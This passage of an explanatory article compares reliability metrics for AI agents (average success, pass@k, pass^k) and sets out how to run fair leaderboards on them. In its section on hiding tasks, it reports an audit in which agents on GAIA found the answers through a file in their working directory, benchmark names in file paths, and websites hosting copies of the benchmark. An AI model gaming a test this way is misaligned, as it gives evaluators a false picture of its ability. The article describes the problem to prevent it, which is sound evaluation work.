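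The model's success rate fell on 126 tasks, but many of these falls may be noise. With 20 runs before training and 20 after, a task with an unchanged success probability of 50% would show a fall about 44% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu found changes larger than the expected noise on 164 tasks, but their counts don't separate gains from losses. In banking support, for example, all 46 such changes could be improvements, so the 28 declines there are weak evidence that training made the model worse at any particular task. A developer who relies on one of those tasks should run it more times before switching to the trained model.

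It is unclear how far the gain extends beyond the sandbox. None of the 187 training tasks is among the 507 test tasks, so the model can't have memorised the test answers. But it trained with the same kind of tools, simulated customer and grader, so it may have learned how this sandbox works as well as how to serve customers. Only tasks from another environment could separate the two. It is less likely that the model merely adapted to one particular customer, because OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat played the customer in training and GPT-5.4-mini did so in the test.

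After training, the model averaged 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. This doesn't show that it would be the better agent for a company outside the benchmark. Li and colleagues list their trained models in a separate group on the leaderboard. That is a sensible rule for any entry trained in a benchmark's own environment.

### Training for pass@k and for pass^k

Li and colleagues rewarded each run on its own, which targets the average success rate. A developer can also train for pass@k or pass^k directly. A small increase in a task's success probability p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase, and its pass^k by kp^(k − 1) times that increase. Training for pass@k would therefore favour tasks the agent rarely solves, while training for pass^k would favour tasks it already solves on most runs.

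| Success probability | Factor for pass^1 | Factor for pass@8 | Factor for pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces a method for training a model to maximize pass@k. Suppose the model attempts a task n times. A correct attempt earns a reward of k/n, and an incorrect one earns k/n multiplied by the estimated chance that k − 1 attempts drawn at random from the others include a correct one. On an easy task, that chance is close to 1, so correct and incorrect attempts earn almost the same reward and the model learns little. On a hard task, a rare success earns much more than a failure.

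They tested the method on mathematics and programming problems. Each cell gives the result of training for pass@1, then for pass@8.

| Model and problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% → 20.7% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% → 48.6% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7% → 35.8% | 61.0% → 71.9% |

Walder and Karkhanis report that training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by about 2. That tradeoff suits code generation but not customer service. They also found that changing k during training can improve both scores.

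The same derivation gives a rule for training on pass^k. If c of n attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets a reward of C(c − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k) and each failed attempt gets 0. With eight attempts and k = 4, the reward for a success is 0.5 if all eight succeed, 0.14 if six do and 0.014 if four do. If three or fewer succeed, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing from tasks it usually fails.

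Such training could raise pass^k while making the agent worse on average. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the easier half of its tasks and 40% on the harder half. Training raises success on the easier tasks to 99%, but success on the harder ones falls to 20%, so customers with difficult requests are half as likely to get help. Pass^8 more than doubles, from 22% to 46%, while the average success rate drops from 65% to 59.5%.

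A developer can guard against this by rejecting any version of the agent whose average falls, and by checking the hardest tasks separately. Targeting pass^k may not be necessary, since Li and colleagues trained only for single-run success and the estimates of pass^k still rose.

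## Running a public leaderboard on a tail metric

Faulty graders, stored answers, repeated submissions and mismatched formulas can all change a ranking even when the agents' reliability stays the same. The organiser can prevent much of this by setting rules before the first entry. Each rule has a drawback, usually more computing time or less freedom for honest entrants.

### Fixing the score in advance

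The published definition of the metric should state the statistic, its estimator, the number of runs, the weight of each task and the score that counts as a pass. Without these details, two entrants may report different quantities under the same name, as almost certainly happened with the two leading pass^20 scores on Thinkingbox-Bench.

The definition also has to cover the conditions of each run. On Claw-Eval's general tasks, Ye and colleagues found that raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. When they made 60% of calls to the simulated services fail or stall at random, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 on these tasks fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell by about four points. If entrants could choose such settings, the rankings would partly reflect those choices.

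A leaderboard also needs a rule for timeouts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) excludes 10 timed-out attempts out of 1,260 from an organic chemistry score, and puts the effect at no more than 0.6 percentage points. The same exclusion could matter more for pass^k, which requires every one of k attempts at a task to succeed. Counting timeouts as failures avoids this problem but penalises an agent for an outage at its provider.

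If the metric is defined early, a mistake in the definition affects every entry. An organiser who has kept the result of every run can correct the formula and rescore all entries without rerunning them.

### Setting minimum amounts of data

Minimums prevent a system from ranking high on a few lucky results. The table gives workable minimums, based on each statistic's error calculations.

| Statistic | Fix in advance | Workable minimum | Resulting precision |
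|---|---|---|---|
| pass^k | k and the number of runs | 400 tasks, k runs each | usually detects a true gap of ten points |
| Worst-group accuracy | the list of groups | 400 examples in the smallest group | standard error of two points at 80% accuracy |
| 5% CVaR | the loss scale and what counts as an outcome | 2,000 outcomes | 100 outcomes in the tail |
| Worst-seed score | m, the number of seeds in the expected minimum | ten training runs for m = 3 | standard error of 1.9 points if seeds vary by five |

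These minimums exclude some worthwhile entries. A university group may be unable to train a model ten times, and a rare language may not have 400 test examples. The organiser can still publish such results without a rank.

### Running the systems and hiding the tasks

An organiser who runs every system can stop entrants from repeating an evaluation privately and submitting the best result. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores verified this way on semi-private tasks, which are not published. Running every system takes time as well as money. The testing window was short, so ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, only at high reasoning effort and left the entry for maximum effort blank.

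The organiser's tools can also give one entrant an advantage. In Claw-Eval's multi-turn tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user and judges the results, and is also one of the models being tested. Ye and colleagues checked for favouritism by giving both roles to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then to GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked first among the three models they re-tested, and its lead didn't shrink.

Agents can find a benchmark's answers even when the prompt leaves them out. Princeton's reliability tracker uses GAIA, a set of questions that often require web browsing, and an audit found three ways for agents to reach the answers. The agent's working directory held a file that included the correct answer. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could identify the test. Many agents also went directly to websites that host copies of GAIA. Princeton removed the answers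 from the file and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked common sites.

Hidden tasks don't stay hidden forever, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers sends every task there. Replacing some of the tasks limits the benefit of having seen them. If an organiser replaces 100 of 500 tasks, comparing scores on the 100 new tasks and the 400 kept is also a rough check for overfitting. For an agent with a pass^k near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the check would reveal only a large drop.

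Limiting submissions reduces how much luck contributes to the best score and how much feedback developers can exploit. Honest developers also lose feedback, so they need a separate public set for practice. The limit should apply per developer, not per account, and the organiser should publish every scored submission, including those the developer would rather withdraw.

### Publishing every run

A table of each run's pass or fail result would let readers recompute pass^k with any estimator and compare two agents task by task. For Thinkingbox-Bench, it would show whether Claude Opus 5's lead of ten perfect records over GPT-6 Astra is significant. Li and colleagues log the full conversation, tool calls, result, execution time and token usage of every run. These logs would also let readers look for outages and grading errors.

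Publishing transcripts reveals the tasks, and entrants can see where they lost points even from the pass/fail results alone. To limit this, an organiser can publish the pass/fail results when a round closes and the transcripts when it retires the tasks.

Publishing a metric's formula lets readers correct the organiser's mistakes. Four readers independently told Princeton that its formula for outcome consistency was wrong. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that passed four runs out of five scored the same as one that passed three. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

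### A budget for 500 tasks and 18 models

Testing 18 models on 500 tasks, with 20 runs per task, requires 180,000 runs. At an assumed 50 cents and ten minutes per run, that would cost 90,000 dollars and take just over six days with 200 runs at a time.

When each task is run 20 times, a task that fails once can no longer count towards pass^20, so running it again doesn't change that score. The organiser could therefore stop running a task after its first failure, provided it has been run at least five times. The first five runs of every task are used to calculate the average, pass@5 and pass^5, and the later runs only show whether the task succeeds all 20 times. The average should exclude these later runs, because tasks that keep succeeding get more of them.

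This rule would cut GPT-6 Astra's runs in Li and colleagues' results from 10,140 to about 6,100, assuming success counts are evenly spread across its mixed tasks. Claude Opus 5, which has perfect records on the most tasks, would need about 6,300.

| Plan for 18 models | Runs | Cost at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 20 runs each | 180,000 | $90,000 |
| The same, stopping after a failure but not before run five | about 110,000 or fewer | $55,000 |
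| 500 tasks, eight runs each, ranked by pass^8 | 72,000 | $36,000 |
| Replacing 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 36,000 more | $18,000 more |

Going from pass^8 to pass^20 makes the test stricter but doesn't make the ranking more precise. With k runs per task, 500 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error over the wider population of tasks is 2.2 points for either statistic. An organiser with money left over should therefore spend it on writing and checking new tasks.

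### Tied ranks

Ranking 18 systems involves 153 pairwise comparisons. If all the systems were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about eight false differences. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by testing each pair at about 0.03%.

Ties don't always sort systems into separate groups. System X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, while X is significantly better than Z. A leaderboard can avoid arbitrary groupings by publishing a range of possible ranks for each system. The best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse.

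The table applies this to eight models on Thinkingbox-Bench, using unbiased pass^20 scores and a correction for 28 comparisons. It treats the models' results as independent.

| Model | pass^20 | Standard error | Possible ranks among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 2.2 | 1–2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.6% | 2.2 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 1.9 | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.1% | 1.8 | 3–7 |
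| GPT-5.6-sol | 16.2% | 1.6 | 4–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 1.5 | 4–8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.4% | 1.5 | 4–8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.7% | 1.2 | 6–8 |

Rank ranges stop developers from advertising a lead that may be noise. They also make the leaderboard less decisive, and a buyer who has to choose one model may still pick the top one. Task-by-task comparisons would probably narrow the ranges, which is another reason to publish every run.

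### Princeton's reliability tracker

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics covering four aspects of reliability, rather than a single tail metric. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task, on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the faulty ones were removed.

| Aspect | Metrics | Part of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
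| Consistency | same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources | yes |
| Robustness | accuracy kept after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | yes |
| Predictability | calibration, discrimination, Brier score | yes, through the Brier score only |
| Safety | share of tasks without violations, severity of violations | no |

Predictability concerns the confidence that an agent states after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

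The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The agent in first place scores 0.82, 0.94 and 0.84 on these, for an overall score of 0.87. Its accuracy is 74.6%, while the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third.

Outcome consistency is the chance that two runs of a task agree minus the chance that they differ, averaged over tasks. For a task with success rate p, this is (2p − 1)², so a 10% success rate scores the same 0.64 as a 90% one. The metric is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, while one with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2.

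Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

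The lack of progress in consistency is easier to interpret than the trend in the overall score, which has three weaknesses:

- Its scale is compressed. The weakest agent has an accuracy of 16.7% but a reliability of 0.69, so a small rise in reliability may be a larger improvement than it looks next to a rise in accuracy.
- Predictability has the most influence on the ranking. It varies by 0.41 among the 15 agents, compared with 0.15 for consistency and for robustness.
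- Accuracy re-enters through the Brier score. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability equal to its accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare catastrophes. But their safety score is itself an average, and equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4% of tasks. A count of severe violations, or a CVaR of severity, would distinguish the two agents.

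They acknowledge that two benchmarks with one agent design each are a narrow sample, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

### MLPerf's limits on slow responses

MLPerf Inference, which ranks computer systems by how fast they run trained models, requires systems to meet a tail latency limit in its server test. Queries arrive at random times, and a system's score is the highest query rate it can handle while a required share of queries, often 99%, finish within a time limit. This restricts how many queries a system can delay to raise its score.

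The minimum number of queries follows from the usual margin of error for a proportion. If t is the required share of queries on time, the rule that Reddi, Cheng and colleagues set out in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) asks for 99% confidence and a margin of one-twentieth of 1 − t:

n = 2.576² × t(1 − t) / ((1 − t)/20)² ≈ 2,654 × t/(1 − t)

| Required share on time | Queries from the formula | Rounded up to a multiple of 8,192 |
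|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23,886 | 24,576 |
| 95% | 50,425 | 57,344 |
| 99% | 262,742 | 270,336 |

The margin shrinks with the tail, so a system exactly at the limit would produce about 2,400 to 2,600 late queries in every row. Running enough queries is practical when each takes milliseconds. For agents that are allowed to fail 5% of their runs, the same rule would require 50,425 runs per agent, about five times as many as on Thinkingbox-Bench.

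Later MLPerf rules added early stopping, which accepts a shorter test if the number of late queries already shows, at 99% confidence, that the system meets the limit. If 99% of queries must be on time, 459 queries are enough when none is late, and 662 when one is. A system close to the limit still needs far more. Early stopping would suit agent benchmarks with a pass mark, because agents far above or below it would need few runs.

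### What developers and benchmarks report

Developers still often report averages in their documents, even when their data would support a tail metric. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five-trial averages for its health benchmarks and for two multilingual benchmarks, MILU and INCLUDE, and a single-trial result for a third, GMMLU. MILU and INCLUDE are scored by accuracy, so the same five trials could also be used to calculate pass^5.

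Benchmark makers differ in which score they rank by. Li and colleagues order their main leaderboard by the average and report pass^20 separately. Ye and colleagues order theirs by pass^3 and also list the average score and pass@3. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on pass^3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the average score, while Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on pass@3. On the image and video tasks, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 on pass^3 by 25.7% to 24.8%, a difference of one task out of 101. Developers can therefore advertise several first places from the three scores, some by margins well within the noise.

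### Which number comes first

Advocates of tail metrics base their case on how much users depend on the system. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from a trial into production. Ye and colleagues add that repeated success separates real ability from luck.

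Supporters of average scores reply that most users make a request once and want it to work the first time. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance. An organiser with few runs can also measure the average more precisely than pass^k.

That advantage doesn't guarantee a clearer ranking. On Thinkingbox-Bench, Claude Opus 5's average has a standard error of 1.9 points and its pass^20 has a standard error of 2.2, but the models differ much more on pass^20 because some concentrate their failures in particular tasks and others don't. Among the six models with the highest averages, excluding those the benchmark's makers trained and added later, pass^20 separates 10 of the 15 pairs at the corrected threshold used for the rank ranges, while the average separates two. The average would be better at detecting a small improvement spread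 evenly over all tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the average, pass@k and pass^k together, with their uncertainties, because each measures something different. For example, no single score would have shown that further training made Qwen3.8-27B succeed more often without clearly helping it solve new tasks.

Publishing all three metrics requires no extra runs, and it exposes agents that gain consistency by repeating stored answers. But a public leaderboard still has to choose one for ranking. For agents that act without review, pass^k is better if the benchmark has several hundred tasks and k reflects how often the same request will recur. For assistants whose users check the result, the average better describes the users' experience.

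An organiser could also copy MLPerf by setting a minimum pass^8 and ranking the agents that qualify by their average success rate. Developers whose agents reached the minimum would have no reason to sacrifice performance on hard tasks for a slightly higher pass^8. Agents close to the minimum would qualify or fail partly by luck, so the organiser would need to give them more runs. It would also need to test them on more tasks if it wanted to make a claim beyond the benchmark's own tasks.
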